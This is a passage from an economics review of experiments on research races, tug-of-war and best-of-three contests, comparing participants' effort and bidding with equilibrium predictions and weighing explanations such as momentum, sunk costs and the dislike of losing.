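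Followers probably lost money by persisting. A player who started behind had roughly a 5% chance of winning a prize of 20. That chance was worth about 1 unit, plus a little for the races that ended in a split. One round of high effort cost 0.8, so the expected winnings would cover little more than one such round. A follower who chose high effort from two points behind narrowed the gap only when the leader chose a lower effort, which leaders did in 27% of cases.

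Still, a follower could lose only 20 cents on a round of high effort, and a successful chase could earn several dollars. A follower who had not worked through the backward induction might well think it worth trying once or twice.

### Leaders who would not coast

Leaders who were two points ahead should have chosen low effort, but they chose high effort 73% of the time. They had some reason to, since most followers at that distance were trying to catch up. But if the leader keeps investing, a two-point lead can shrink only to one point in a single round, and the leader can still hold off the follower from there by choosing high effort. Defending a round too early cost 0.6 units, or 15 cents.

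Behavior at larger leads is harder to explain as defense. From five points ahead, leaders coasted in about 72% of their decisions, although almost all followers at that distance had given up. Most of the remaining choices were presumably high effort, since leaders hardly ever chose zero at smaller gaps. Against a rival who has quit, high effort gains two points for 0.8, while two rounds of coasting would gain them for 0.4. The extra cost is only 10 cents, and the race ends sooner. Some leaders may have been impatient, since rounds lasted about a minute, and others may have wanted to make sure of the prize.

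Followers came close to the prediction once they were far behind, but a sizable minority of leaders kept spending too much. This is one of the more informative results on whether leaders slacken, because the predicted choice for leaders, low effort, is the middle option, so they could have erred in either direction. At gaps of two to four points, they chose high effort at least eleven times as often as zero.

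Average effort was nevertheless in the predicted order. On the scale from 0 to 2, level players averaged 1.65 in the long races, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. In the short races, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. Leaders clearly invested more than followers, which they mostly had not done in Zizzo's experiment. Progress was certain here, so followers had less reason to keep hoping. That may explain the different result, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

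### Too much spending, but not from a level start

Kassab and Xie measured waste as efficiency loss, the percentage by which a pair's joint earnings fell short of the maximum possible. The table also shows the cost of a race, calculated from their figures as the prize of 20 minus the pair's joint earnings. This equals the pair's combined spending in all but the five races without a winner.

| Starting points | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Predicted efficiency loss | Actual efficiency loss |
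|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 38% | 27.1% |
| 2 and 0 | 2.8 | 6.3 | None | 20.2% |
| 4 and 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | None | 13.6% |
| 8 and 8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 17% | 14.4% |
| 10 and 8 | 1.2 | 3.1 | None | 10% |
| 12 and 8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | None | 6% |

The cost was at least double the equilibrium amount in the uneven races but below it in the level ones, by about a fifth in the long race and a tenth in the short one. The same people overinvested or underinvested depending on where they started, much as in the perpetual races of Breitmoser and his co-authors.

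Races that began level cost less than predicted because they often did not stay level. Tied players chose high effort 82% of the time, and a gap could open if one of them mistakenly chose lower effort for a single round. That mistake could save the two players money overall, because uneven races tend to be cheaper.

The effect was strongest among inexperienced players on a long course. In theory, every race that starts level ends in a split prize. In the sessions that began with long races, 56.5% of the players who started level at zero won or shared the prize, which implies that at most 6 of the 23 races ended in a split. When the same people later started level at 8, 91.3% won or shared the prize, so at least 19 of the 23 races ended in a split.

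### Does the bonus keep followers in the race?

The bonus may also explain why some followers persisted. If a player quits, both players lose the bonus, so both may have had a reason to keep the follower active.

This is correct for the leader. A leader who needs 14 points pays 2.8 to reach the target alone at low effort. If the follower also invests at low effort throughout, the bonus doubles the leader's speed and halves the leader's cost to 1.4. But the follower also pays 1.4 and wins nothing. The bonus raises both scores equally, so it doesn't bring the follower any closer to the leader, and points have no value to the loser.

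The bonus can even hurt a follower's chances by shortening the race. Suppose a follower starts a short race with 8 points to the leader's 12, and chooses high effort while the leader chooses lower effort. Both would reach 16 after four rounds without the bonus, but with it the leader gets there after two, when the follower has 14.

The choices at close range also count against this explanation. Low effort is enough to earn the bonus, but followers who were two points behind chose high effort more than three times as often as low. They paid an extra 0.6 to gain one more point, which makes sense only as an attempt to catch up. Most leaders with a two-point lead also chose high effort, whereas a leader who wanted company would have chosen low effort to keep the follower hopeful.

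Kassab and Xie find that players invested more after a round in which they had received the bonus. In a regression that controls for the size of the gap, effort on the scale from 0 to 2 was about 0.3 higher for tied players, 0.5 higher for leaders and 1.0 higher for followers. They interpret this as an incentive effect of the spillover.

However, a player receives the bonus only after a round in which both players invested. Followers who had already quit are therefore all in the group without a bonus, and most of them did not invest in the next round either. Determined followers are mostly in the group with one. The regression would show a large difference between the groups even if nobody cared about the bonus. A race without spillovers would have shown whether the bonus affected investment, but every race in the experiment included them.

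Other experiments did vary the spillover. Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues review two of them in *Public Subsidies and Cooperation in R&D Activities*. In Isaac and Reynolds's 1988 invention game, people invested less when they could keep less of the benefit. In Sigrid Suetens's 2005 experiment, pairs made research decisions over 27 rounds, with either no spillover or a full one. When they could not make agreements, they invested less with the full spillover. These results go in the opposite direction from Kassab and Xie's regression, perhaps because a rival in those games could benefit without doing any research, while nobody in Kassab and Xie's race can wait for free knowledge.

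### Practice

Kassab and Xie's participants moved closer to equilibrium as they gained experience. Followers' average effort fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second in sessions that began with long races, and from 0.97 to 0.59 in sessions that began with short races. Because effort fell in both orders, race length alone can't explain the decline.

Excluding one-point gaps, the share of all choices that matched the prediction rose from 44% to 52% when the long races came first and from 50% to 68% when they came second. Leaders improved only when the long races came second, from 43% to 60%. When the long races came first, leaders' share stayed at around a third, perhaps because a leader who wastes money usually wins anyway and gets little sign of the mistake, while a follower who chases and fails ends the race with a loss.

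There were only ten races, and the trend suggests that more practice would have brought behavior even closer to the theory. Whether the early or late races are a better guide to real research depends on how often the competitors have raced before. A firm may enter only a few major patent races, against rivals it has not raced before.

### Races in which rivals can cooperate

Kassab and Xie's players could not talk or make agreements, and players who were level rarely held back for the sake of joint earnings. In Silipo's 2005 experiment, as Acconcia and colleagues describe it, two players invested in research period by period until one or both had enough knowledge for a discovery. These players could form a joint venture and share the costs, but either could leave it in any period and continue alone.

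A player who made the discovery alone took the whole profit. If both players made it separately, chance decided which of them won. Partners who made it together shared the market. Their prize was high in some races, as if the firms would compete only mildly when selling the product, and low in others, as if they would compete hard.

Silipo built on the race of Fudenberg and colleagues, so the payoffs worked out above roughly indicate the incentives. Level players have much to gain from a truce, since each ends up with 5.2 if both go all out and 8.4 if both coast. A leader who is two points ahead has no such reason to cooperate, because that player can expect to keep 17.2 alone and would give up half the prize by sharing it. Silipo's theory predicts that level players cooperate at the outset and that players separated by more than one step never do.

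It also predicts when cooperation ends. Partners have many rounds of costs left to share early in the race but few near the finish, while the profit from discovering alone stays the same. They should therefore separate in the last stage if the joint prize is low, but stay together until the discovery if it is high enough.

The 86 races in the experiment supported these predictions about who cooperates and when they stop, though less cleanly than the theory suggests. Acconcia and colleagues also report that when the prize was high, more races ended in a joint discovery and partners were more likely to cooperate throughout. Whether cooperation broke down near the finish therefore depended on what the partners could expect to earn together afterwards.

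A binding agreement removes the temptation. In Suetens's experiment, some pairs could sign binding contracts to invest equal amounts. With a full spillover, these pairs invested the amount that was best for both, well above what pairs without contracts invested. Pairs who could only send non-binding messages also came close to that amount with a full spillover, although in theory the messages should have had no effect. With no spillover, the pairs who could only send messages behaved as the theory predicts for rivals who cannot cooperate.

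*Public subsidies and cooperation in research and development* reports a laboratory study of six markets. Cooperation became more likely as spillovers increased and less likely as market competition increased. The experimenters then repeated the six markets with a subsidy for participants who cooperated. Where the subsidy was large enough to change the incentives, cooperation rose substantially, but investment in research fell.

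## The tug-of-war experiment of Deck and Sheremeta

Players in Kassab and Xie's race never lost points, so a lead could shrink only if the follower invested more than the leader. In a tug-of-war that requires a three-win lead, a player ahead by two needs one more win to take the prize but falls behind after three straight losses.

A race to three wins takes at most five battles. A tug-of-war with a winning margin of three has no maximum length, and if each player wins half the battles, it takes nine on average. (The average is the square of the margin.)

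In a tug-of-war with all-pay battles, theory predicts one hard battle followed by no fighting, rather than the long and expensive fight one might expect. Deck and Sheremeta (2018) tested this prediction in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, which reports what they believe was the first experiment on the tug-of-war. They circulated an earlier version in 2015 and published the article in the *European Journal of Political Economy* in 2019.

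### From Harris and Vickers to an exact solution

According to *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006), Harris and Vickers seem to have been the first to analyze the tug-of-war formally. In the Harris and Vickers model, the outcome of each battle depends partly on luck, so a firm can choose a definite amount of effort in equilibrium, but the equations are so difficult that nobody had found a complete solution. Budd, Harris and Vickers studied a similar problem in 1993, using approximations for extreme cases and computer simulations for the rest.

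Konrad and Kovenock removed luck by making each battle an all-pay auction. This let them solve the game exactly and prove that it has only one Markov perfect equilibrium.

Their players also discount the future. A prize that arrives one battle later is worth a fraction δ of its value, where δ is between 0 and 1. A more impatient player has a lower δ. If δ is 0.9, a prize of 100 is worth 90 if it arrives one battle later and 81 if it arrives two battles later.

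### Why the follower gives up after one defeat

In a single all-pay auction between two players for a prize worth W, neither can settle on a fixed bid, because the rival would bid slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each player picks a bid at random, with every amount from 0 to W equally likely. A bid of x then wins with probability x/W, so it brings in x on average and costs x, for an average profit of zero. Each player bids W/2 on average, so their combined bids average W, the full value of the prize.

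Suppose, for illustration, that a tug-of-war has a prize of 100, a winning margin of two and a δ of 0.9. Assume for the moment that being level is worth nothing to either player.

A follower who is one win behind gets nothing by losing the next battle, and winning it only restores a tie, which by assumption is also worth nothing. So the follower bids zero. The leader can then win by bidding zero too, because in Konrad and Kovenock's model the player with the advantage wins when bids are equal. Without that rule, the leader would have to bid the smallest possible amount. Either way, the leader collects 100 one battle later, so a lead of one win is worth 90.

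When the players are level, the winner of the battle gets a position that will be worth 90 in the next period, or 81 now. The loser gets nothing, so the players are in an all-pay auction for a prize of 81. Each bids 40.5 on average and expects no profit, so being level is worth nothing, as assumed.

The follower could win the second battle for a penny because the leader isn't bidding. But winning would lead to another round of ruinous bidding, so the follower doesn't bid either, and a single defeat effectively ends the contest.

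Konrad and Kovenock point to similar behavior among animals, which may fight over rank but have less reason to go on fighting once their ranks differ.

### Three changes that should have the same effect

If a player must get k wins ahead to collect a prize of V, the highest bid in the first battle is δᵏV and the average bid is half of that. A larger required margin lowers bids only because it delays the prize, since the extra battles cost nothing once someone is ahead. A smaller prize or greater impatience also lowers δᵏV, so either can have exactly the same effect on bids as a larger margin.

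| Contest | Winning margin | Prize | δ | Average first bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 40.5 |
| Longer margin | 3 | 100 | 0.9 | 36.5 |
| Smaller prize | 2 | 90 | 0.9 | 36.5 |
| Greater impatience | 2 | 100 | 0.854 | 36.5 |

In all four contests, the players should bid nothing once one of them is ahead.

### The first battle depends on an exact match

The prediction of a hard-fought first battle holds only if the players are equals. Suppose the prize is worth 120 to one player and 100 to the other, with a margin of two and a δ of 0.9 as before. By Konrad and Kovenock's formulas, the stronger player, who values the prize more, bids an average of 6.0 in the first battle and the weaker player bids 0.7, compared with 40.5 each for equals. The stronger player wins this battle 94% of the time and then takes the prize without spending anything more.

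The weaker player bids so little because winning the first battle would not decide the contest. The stronger player would then be one defeat from losing and would fight back. Bids in the second battle would average 33 from the stronger player and 38 from the weaker one. So the heaviest bidding can come late, but only in the unusual case where the weaker player gets ahead.

Inequality between the players matters more when they are patient. If they discount the future heavily, a player who values the prize less can make up for it by being closer to victory. But when players hardly discount, the stronger player wins without effort from every position except one defeat away from losing.

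### What participants did

Deck and Sheremeta ran the contest with all-pay battles and examined the three changes in the table: a longer margin, a smaller prize and greater impatience. Participants often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later battles. Their bids tended to rise as the contest went on, contrary to the theory. The longer margin reduced bidding more than the smaller prize or greater impatience did, although the theory predicted the same effect for all three.

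The 2015 version reports the low first bids without qualification, but the 2018 version adds the word "often", which suggests that participants did not underbid under all conditions.

Low first bids reduce total spending and high later bids increase it, so these findings don't establish that participants overinvested in the contest as a whole. The later bids do show that participants kept competing once one player was ahead, when theory predicts that both will bid zero. A positive average bid at that stage could come from followers, leaders, or both.

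Mago and Sheremeta (2017), in *Multi-Battle Contests*, found a similar pattern in a best-of-three experiment with all-pay battles, where theory also predicts no bids after the first battle. Participants bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted later. The contest should always have ended after two battles, but 38% of the time the loser of the first battle won the second and forced a third, so many followers evidently had not quit. In this experiment, total bids were above the prediction, and participants could expect to lose money.

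The similarity between the two experiments makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a feature specific to the tug-of-war, such as its unlimited length.

### Why people might hold back and then fight

Perhaps participants spread their spending across the battles because they didn't see that the first one was decisive. Someone willing to spend 40 on a contest with a margin of two might plan to bid 20 in each of two battles, which is too little in the first and too much in the second. With a margin of three, the same 40 has to cover at least three battles, so the planned bid falls by a third, to about 13. A 10% cut in the prize would probably lower the bid by much less. This explanation accounts for all the results except the rise in bids over time.

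Participants could also have bid cautiously at first because they expected to have to defend a lead. Suppose that, in every battle after the first, the leader must spend 10 to stay ahead and the follower spends 5 in vain. Being ahead is then worth less, and the average first bid in the starting case falls from 40.5 to 38.3. The smaller prize lowers it to 34.2 and the greater impatience to 34.3, but the longer margin lowers it to 32.2 because it adds another battle in which the players spend money. Expecting later fights can therefore explain, at least in direction, both the low first bids and the extra effect of the margin, but not why anyone fights later.

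Low first bids may be part of the reason followers don't quit. In equilibrium, the follower quits because tied players bid so much that a tie is worth nothing. If tied players bid only 20 on average, about half the equilibrium amount, a tie in the starting case is worth about 15, so a follower has something to gain from drawing level. But the effect is small. The best replies are average bids of only 1.1 for the follower and 6.6 for the leader, and the follower wins about 9% of the time.

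Mistakes would add to this, since players whose predicted bid is zero can err only upwards, like some of the followers in the Zurich experiment. But mistakes alone don't obviously explain low *first* bids. A confused player who picked an amount at random between zero and the full prize of 100 would bid 50 on average, more than the predicted 40.5.

Other explanations involve motives besides money. In *New Hampshire Effect*, Mago and Sheremeta report another experiment with sequential battles, and suggest that participants enjoyed winning and were reluctant to abandon money they had already spent. But participants in that experiment overspent in every battle, including the first. The enjoyment of winning should raise first bids in a tug-of-war too, so it fits only half of Deck and Sheremeta's result. Sunk costs fit somewhat better because participants have spent nothing before the first battle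 and their spending adds up as the contest goes on.

A dislike of losing could also matter. Konrad and Kovenock assume that the loser gets nothing, and contrast this with a model McAfee published in 2000, in which the final loser suffers a penalty. Players in McAfee's model may continue for ever with very little effort, but they fight harder when one of them is close to final defeat. Participants who hated losing might behave the same way even without a penalty, raising their bids as the end approached.

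In a short contest, though, a dislike of losing also raises first bids. In the starting case, if losing felt as bad as giving up another 20, the average first bid would rise from 40.5 to 47. In the next battle, the leader would bid less than 2 on average and the follower almost nothing. A dislike of losing therefore explains little of the pattern in a contest with a margin of two.

Differences in how much the players value winning would lower first bids, as in the example with prizes of 120 and 100. Some participants surely cared more about winning than others, even with the same money at stake. But the prediction for unequal players assumes that each knows how much the other values the prize, and participants in a laboratory would have had trouble working that out.

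Average bids may rise during the contest simply because of which pairs are still playing. A tug-of-war ends early if one player gives up, so the pairs still playing in the sixth battle tend to be those in which both players fight. The average would then rise from battle to battle even if nobody changed their behavior. Showing that people escalate would require evidence that the same players bid more at the same score later in the contest. This would also contradict the Markov assumption directly, since only the history would differ.

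No single explanation accounts for all four findings. The closest account is probably that subjects spread their money across the battles, and that sunk costs or selection explain the rise.

### When theory expects the fighting to last

Followers have better reason to continue when luck helps to decide the battles. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) describes a scale that connects the two rules economists usually use. A player who bids x against y wins with probability

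x^γ/(x^γ + y^γ).

When γ is 0, each battle is a coin toss regardless of the bids. When γ is 1, the battle is a lottery contest, and as γ grows without limit, it approaches an all-pay auction. A bid of 30 against a bid of 10 wins 50% of the time at γ = 0, 75% at γ = 1, and 96% at γ = 3.

*Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan, 2020) solves the tug-of-war with these noisier battles. The model also has a single Markov perfect equilibrium in which players don't randomize, but both players keep spending until the last battle. A follower sometimes wins, so the lead can switch between players.

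The table applies both rules to the starting case, with a prize of 100, a margin of two and a δ of 0.9.

| Position | Average bid, all-pay auction | Bid, lottery contest |
|---|---|---|
| Level, each player | 40.5 | 15.3 |
| One win ahead | 0 | 10.0 |
| One win behind | 0 | 1.8 |

With a lottery, players spend less in the first battle and more in the second than under the all-pay rule, and the follower wins the second battle 16% of the time. Deck and Sheremeta's participants differed from the all-pay prediction in the same direction, as if luck mattered more in their battles than it did under the rules.

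Luck does not explain their response to the longer margin. In the lottery version, increasing the margin to three should lower the first bid from 15.3 to 13.7, almost the same effect as the smaller prize (13.7) or the greater impatience (14.0). The extra battle adds little to the expected cost because a follower who is two wins behind has nearly given up.

Klumpp (2021), in *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, considered players who have a fixed budget for the whole contest. In equilibrium, they put the same share of their remaining resources into each battle. Followers have less reason to quit when they can't keep what they save. This may apply to a research team whose grant pays for only one project, but not to a firm that can return unspent money to its shareholders.

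Luck keeps followers in the contest, but their effort doesn't stay high. Deng and colleagues proved that, in a tug-of-war with enough luck in each battle, the leader's chance of winning the next battle approaches certainty as the lead grows, even if the finish is still far away. For example, in a lottery tug-of-war without discounting and with a margin of three, a follower who is one win behind has about a 19% chance of winning the next battle, and a follower who is two wins behind has about a 2% chance.

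A larger margin therefore adds battles without adding much spending. In the same example, two players who start level spend a combined average of 62.8 when the margin is two and 63.2 when it is three. In the all-pay version, by contrast, equal players spend the full discounted value of the prize in a single battle.

Deng and colleagues found that fighting continues at nearly full strength only if a contest meets two conditions, which they call transient dominance. The leader must still have enough reason to push for the final victory, and the follower must always have a good enough chance of reversing the lead, however long the leader has held it. A tug-of-war only partly fits this description, because each win by the follower takes back one step, so a lead of ten takes ten net wins to erase.

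Their simplest remedy is a random reset, in which the score has some chance of returning to zero after each battle, whatever the lead. A leader then has reason to finish quickly, and a follower can hope to compete again on equal terms. When winning requires a large lead, total spending comes close to the value of the prize.

Deng and colleagues also designed what they call an iterated incumbency contest, in which changes in the environment keep any player from building a permanent advantage. Total spending again approaches the value of the prize as the contest gets longer. They suggest that the model fits rivalry over emerging technologies and the "Red Queen" effect in evolution, in which competitors have to keep improving just to hold their position.

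In the contest Deck and Sheremeta tested, luck played no part in the battles and no player could erase a large lead at once. Participants' persistence must therefore have come from mistakes, motives besides money, or a failure to look far enough ahead.

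## Best-of-three contests: does an early win change incentives or confidence?

A player who wins the first battle of a best-of-three contest often goes on to win the second. Economists call this momentum and have two main explanations for it. In strategic momentum, the leader spends more on the second battle because the leader has more to gain from winning it than the follower does. In psychological momentum, the first victory itself may make the winner more confident or determined and the loser less so, even when both have the same amount at stake.

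Someone who wants a lagging research team to keep going can raise its stakes, for instance by paying for intermediate results, but this may not help if the team has lost confidence.

### A contest with equal stakes

Mago and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by running three versions of the contest, each with 36 students. The first was the plain contest for a prize of 100 francs. The second added a prize of 25 francs for every battle won. The third kept these battle prizes but made luck matter more, so that a bid of 30 had a 61% chance of beating a bid of 10, instead of 75%.

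They chose the numbers in the third version to give the leader and the follower equal stakes in the second battle. The winner of a deciding third battle collects 125 francs. Because luck matters more in this version, each player bids only 12.5 in equilibrium and expects a net gain of 50. In the second battle, the leader gets 125 by winning and a position worth 50 by losing. The follower gets 25 plus a position worth 50 by winning, and nothing by losing. Each has 75 at stake, so theory predicts equal bids. If the first battle's winners still bid more than its losers, strategic momentum could not be the reason. The third battle offers a similar test in all three versions, since the players are level by then.

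The table gives the average bids in francs, with the equilibrium predictions in parentheses.

| | Plain contest | Battle prizes | Battle prizes, more luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First battle, each player | 22.2 (16.4) | 27.2 (21.2) | 22.3 (7.5) |
| Second battle, leader | 28.5 (14.1) | 37.0 (22.0) | 24.4 (7.5) |
| Second battle, follower | 23.5 (4.7) | 28.1 (13.2) | 23.3 (7.5) |
| Third battle, winner of the second | 33.2 (25.0) | 40.6 (31.3) | 25.3 (12.5) |
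| Third battle, loser of the second | 31.7 (25.0) | 38.1 (31.3) | 24.3 (12.5) |
| Total per player | 60.8 (32.0) | 76.3 (50.5) | 58.2 (21.3) |
| Contests that ended in two battles | 61% (75%) | 58% (63%) | 51% (50%) |

Leaders bid significantly more than followers in the two versions where leaders had more at stake. Where the stakes were equal, the gap was only about 1 franc and could easily be noise (p = 0.20). In the third battle, the winner of the second did not bid significantly more than the other player in any version. Students who won one contest also did not bid more at the start of the next. Mago and her co-authors conclude that they observed strategic momentum and found no evidence of psychological momentum.

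The students also overinvested heavily. In the plain contest they spent almost twice the equilibrium amount and lost about 11 francs per contest on average, instead of gaining the predicted 18. Bids fell with practice but were still above the prediction in the last five contests.

First bids in the plain contest were about a third higher than predicted. In the second battle, leaders bid twice the predicted amount and followers bid five times the predicted amount, and more than half of the excess spending came in this battle. Students who lost the first battle bid slightly more in the second than the average student had bid in the first, rather than cutting their bids sharply. The only sign of discouragement was that they bid less than the leaders.

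Theory predicted that followers would stay in the contest, though with a much smaller bid. Given how much everyone spent, they would have done better to quit. Followers won 39% of the second battles, and a win took them to a third battle that was worth only about 17.5 francs to each player, because both bid so much in it. Followers therefore spent 23.5 francs on average for a chance worth about 7 francs. No bid is profitable for a follower with 17.5 francs at stake against a leader who bids 28.5.

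The leaders' behavior is easier to defend. Against a follower who bids 23.5 francs, the leader's best reply is about 20, well above the equilibrium bid of 14.1. Leaders were therefore right to bid more than the equilibrium amount, although they bid about 8 francs more than the best reply.

However, the evidence for strategic momentum may partly reflect bidding habits. High bidders are more likely to win the first battle, and they may also tend to bid high in the second. The spread of first bids suggests that first-battle winners had bid roughly 10 francs more than losers in the plain contest, about 8 more with battle prizes, and only about 2 more with more luck. Habit alone could therefore produce a larger second-battle gap between winners and losers in the first two versions than in the third, as strategic momentum would. The regressions control for lasting differences between students,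 which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Bids in the third battle can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because each player has won once by then.

### Letting chance choose the winner

Descamps, Ke and Page (2022), in *How success breeds success*, avoided this problem. Their 438 participants, at two Australian universities, did real work, typing strings of 20 characters backwards for up to ten minutes a round. A player's chance of winning a round equaled that player's share of the strings the pair had completed, and the first to win two rounds received $20. Each second of work cost half a cent, so a full round cost $3, but players could stop at any time.

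Before the contest, the experimenters measured everyone's performance at the task. They paired the best performer with the second best, the third with the fourth, and so on. They told the participants about this rule, so each player knew that the opponent was about equally good.

Descamps and colleagues compared each first-round winner with losers whose chances of winning had been within 2.5 percentage points of the winner's. For example, among players who typed enough to have a 60% chance of winning the round, the computer's random draw made some winners and others losers. Since their chances were the same before the draw, a later difference between the two groups must come from having won or lost.

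Winning the first round had a large effect on performance in the second. First-round winners completed 4.0 more strings than comparable losers, compared with an average of about 19. They also worked almost two minutes longer, typed faster, and were 20 percentage points more likely to win the second round.

This is close to the earlier experiment's result. In the plain contest run by Mago and her co-authors, the winner of the first battle won the second 61% of the time and the loser 39%, a gap of 22 percentage points. The two experiments found momentum of roughly the same size, but their results support different explanations for it.

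### What does a win tell the winner?

Descamps and his co-authors looked for the cause of momentum by replacing parts of the contest with simulated die rolls. In one version, the die decided the first round. The leader then had more at stake, as in an ordinary best-of-three, but had not beaten anyone at typing. In another version, the die decided the third round. A tie after two rounds was then worth $10 to each player, because nobody had to work in the deciding round. Both players had $10 at stake in the second round, so there was no strategic reason for momentum.

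The last version also used a die for the third round, but after the first round the screen showed how much work both players had done and what their chances of winning had been. The result of the draw therefore gave them no further information about who was better.

The table shows the effect of winning the first round on performance in the second, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Version | Extra strings completed | Increase in chance of winning, in percentage points |
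|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contest | 4.0 (0.6 to 7.4) | 20 (9 to 30) |
| Die decides first round | 0.9 (−1.5 to 3.3) | 5 (−2 to 11) |
| Die decides third round | 2.7 (0.5 to 4.9) | 8 (3 to 13) |
| Die decides third round, performance shown | 0.3 (−2.8 to 3.5) | 4 (−4 to 12) |

The second row is the test of strategic momentum, and a rough calculation shows how large the effect should have been if the half cent a second was the only cost of working. Both players should then work the full ten minutes in a deciding round, which is worth $10 − $3 = $7 to each. In the second round, the leader therefore has $13 at stake and the follower $7. In equilibrium, the leader works almost the full ten minutes and the follower stops after a little over five. The leader should win 65% of the time and the follower 35%, a gap of 30 points. The observed gap was 5 points, and the top of the confidence interval is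 only 11.

The followers in this version kept working when theory predicted that they would stop early. This may be because participants didn't mind typing, since the alternative was to sit idle in the laboratory. The less they minded the effort, the smaller the predicted gap would be.

Descamps and colleagues favor an explanation based on information, in which players tried harder after a win because they took it as a sign that they were the stronger of the two, even though they knew they were well matched. The players' stated beliefs fit this account. In the ordinary contest, a win added 19 percentage points to players' estimate of their chance of outperforming the opponent in the next round. When the screen had already shown both players' performance, a win had no effect on this estimate.

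Whether to call this psychological momentum depends partly on how the term is defined. A player who learns about the opponent's strength and adjusts may be acting rationally. The usual strategic models leave out such learning because they assume that both players know each other's abilities from the start. But some of the participants' confidence was harder to justify. Players who were ahead because of a die roll raised their estimate of their chance of winning the next round by 12 points, far more than their actual chance rose.

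The evidence for the information account is weaker than the pattern of significant and insignificant results suggests. It depends heavily on the difference between the last two rows of the table, where the effect falls from 2.7 strings to 0.3. That difference has a margin of error of nearly 4 strings, so it could be due to chance. There is better evidence that a real first round matters, since the fall from 20 points in the ordinary contest to 5 when a die decides the first round is probably too large to be noise.

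### Choosing a number or doing the work

The task can explain part of the disagreement. In Mago et al.'s experiment, a bid of 20 was equally effective whoever made it, and both bids were shown after each battle, so a win was not evidence of ability. If momentum comes from learning who is stronger, it should not appear in such a contest when the stakes are equal, and the experiment found none in that case.

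The task may explain why only one experiment found strategic momentum, but this is less clear because the amount of practice also differed. Students who chose a number could save money immediately by entering a smaller one, and they had a calculator that showed their chances of winning. Someone who has settled into typing may just carry on. However, Mago's students played 20 contests, while the Australian participants played only one, and people may need several attempts to see how the third round affects the value of the second.

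Descamps and colleagues tested whether people who were better at working backwards responded more strongly to the stakes. Some participants attempted four puzzles that required this skill, and those who did better showed no stronger response. This is a weak test, because only 22 people in the relevant version solved more than two puzzles.

Professional tennis players perform a real task that they have practiced a great deal. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Does Success Breed Success?*, studied balls that landed very close to the lines, where small random differences affect who wins the point. Among men, winning a point raised the chance of winning the next one. Mago and her co-authors also cite a study by Malueg and Yates, which found strategic but not psychological momentum in matches between equally skilled players. People evidently can respond to the stakes while doing real work, which makes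 lack of practice a more plausible reason for the Australian result, although tennis players also compete for much more money.

In *Momentum in contests and its underlying behavioral mechanisms*, Kubitz, Page and Wan (2024) removed the strategic motive by having participants play two separate contests, each with its own prize and a new opponent. In each contest, the player who completed more strings won. People who had narrowly won the first contest performed better in the second than people who had narrowly lost. Mago's students, who chose numbers instead of completing strings, had shown no such effect from one contest to the next. This suggests that the task matters for psychological momentum.

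The same experiment raises doubts about the information account. A big win should teach players more about their ability than a narrow one, but Kubitz and his co-authors found no effect of the winning margin. They think it more likely that winners come to want the next prize more and losers persuade themselves that it isn't worth much. To find out how much the task matters, experimenters would have to run the same contest with both tasks and give participants equal practice.

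### When losing carries a penalty

In the contests so far, a player who gives up only misses out on the prize, but a firm that loses a race may also lose its existing business. Gelder (2014) added a loser's penalty to a two-player race and found that the follower may then make a last stand, while the leader defends a lead that comes under threat. When the penalty is large relative to the prize, the race often stays close.

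A follower who is far behind can still have a reason to bid if the loser of the race pays a penalty. In an illustrative race with all-pay battles, the winner receives 100 and the loser pays 100 as soon as the race ends, and each battle of delay reduces a payment's present value by 10%. The leader needs one more win and the follower needs three. In equilibrium, the cost of bidding offsets any expected gain from a comeback, so the follower's position is worth −100. Winning the next battle would at least delay the penalty, reducing its present cost to 90, so the follower has 10 at stake in that battle.

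The leader doesn't have much more at stake than the follower. A win brings in 100 at once, while a loss leaves the leader in a strong position worth 90, or 81 after the delay, so the leader has 19 at stake. The follower wins this battle about a quarter of the time. If the follower gets within two wins of the prize, the leader would lose the whole advantage with another defeat. The leader then has 190 at stake, and the follower's chance of winning the next battle falls to about 3%. Without the penalty, a follower in either position has nothing at stake and surrenders.

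Gelder and Kovenock (2017), in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*, compared laboratory contests with and without a penalty for losing. Theory predicted that players who fell behind would persist in one kind of contest but not in the other. Averages over all participants gave these predictions mixed support. The evidence was clearer at the individual level, where most participants followed one of a few recognizable strategies. Some surrendered when they fell behind and others made a last stand, and how often each happened depended on how important the penalty was.

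The most common strategy, however, was to escalate, which Gelder and Kovenock's 2016 working paper describes as contrary to the theory. Bids also tended to rise during Deck and Sheremeta's tug-of-war, where losing carried no penalty. People responded to the cost of losing, but many who kept fighting were not following last-stand reasoning.

### Pursuing a beaten rival

In a three-player tournament, a player can have a reason not to compete in a match that looks easy to win. In *Three-player round-robin tournaments in the lab*, Lauber, March and Sahm (2026) had 138 participants play 20 tournaments each for a prize of 600 points. Player 1 played Player 2 first and then Player 3, and Players 2 and 3 met in the last match. Anyone who won both of their matches took the prize, and if each player won one match, a random draw decided the winner. Half the participants played matches under all-pay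 rules and half played lottery contests.

Suppose Player 2 beats Player 1 in the first match, and Player 1 then meets Player 3. Under all-pay rules, Player 3 should bid nothing, because beating Player 1 would only lead to an all-pay final between equals, which is worth nothing to either player, as in a best-of-three. Player 1 should therefore win the second match with a bid close to zero.

Participants in the role of Player 3 did the opposite. They bid almost twice as much as Player 1 and won 67% of these matches, which took them into an expensive final. Lauber and colleagues call this a "dissipation trap". Across the all-pay tournaments, Player 3 lost an average of about 102 points per tournament, while Players 1 and 2 lost 31 and 36. Together the three spent 769 points competing for a prize of 600, while theory predicted they would spend 300.

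According to the regression estimates, an experienced Player 3 bid about 176 points after Player 1 had won the first match and about 111 after Player 1 had lost it. The equilibrium bids are 145 and 0. Player 1's loss therefore discouraged Player 3, as predicted, but the drop in bids was less than half the predicted size.

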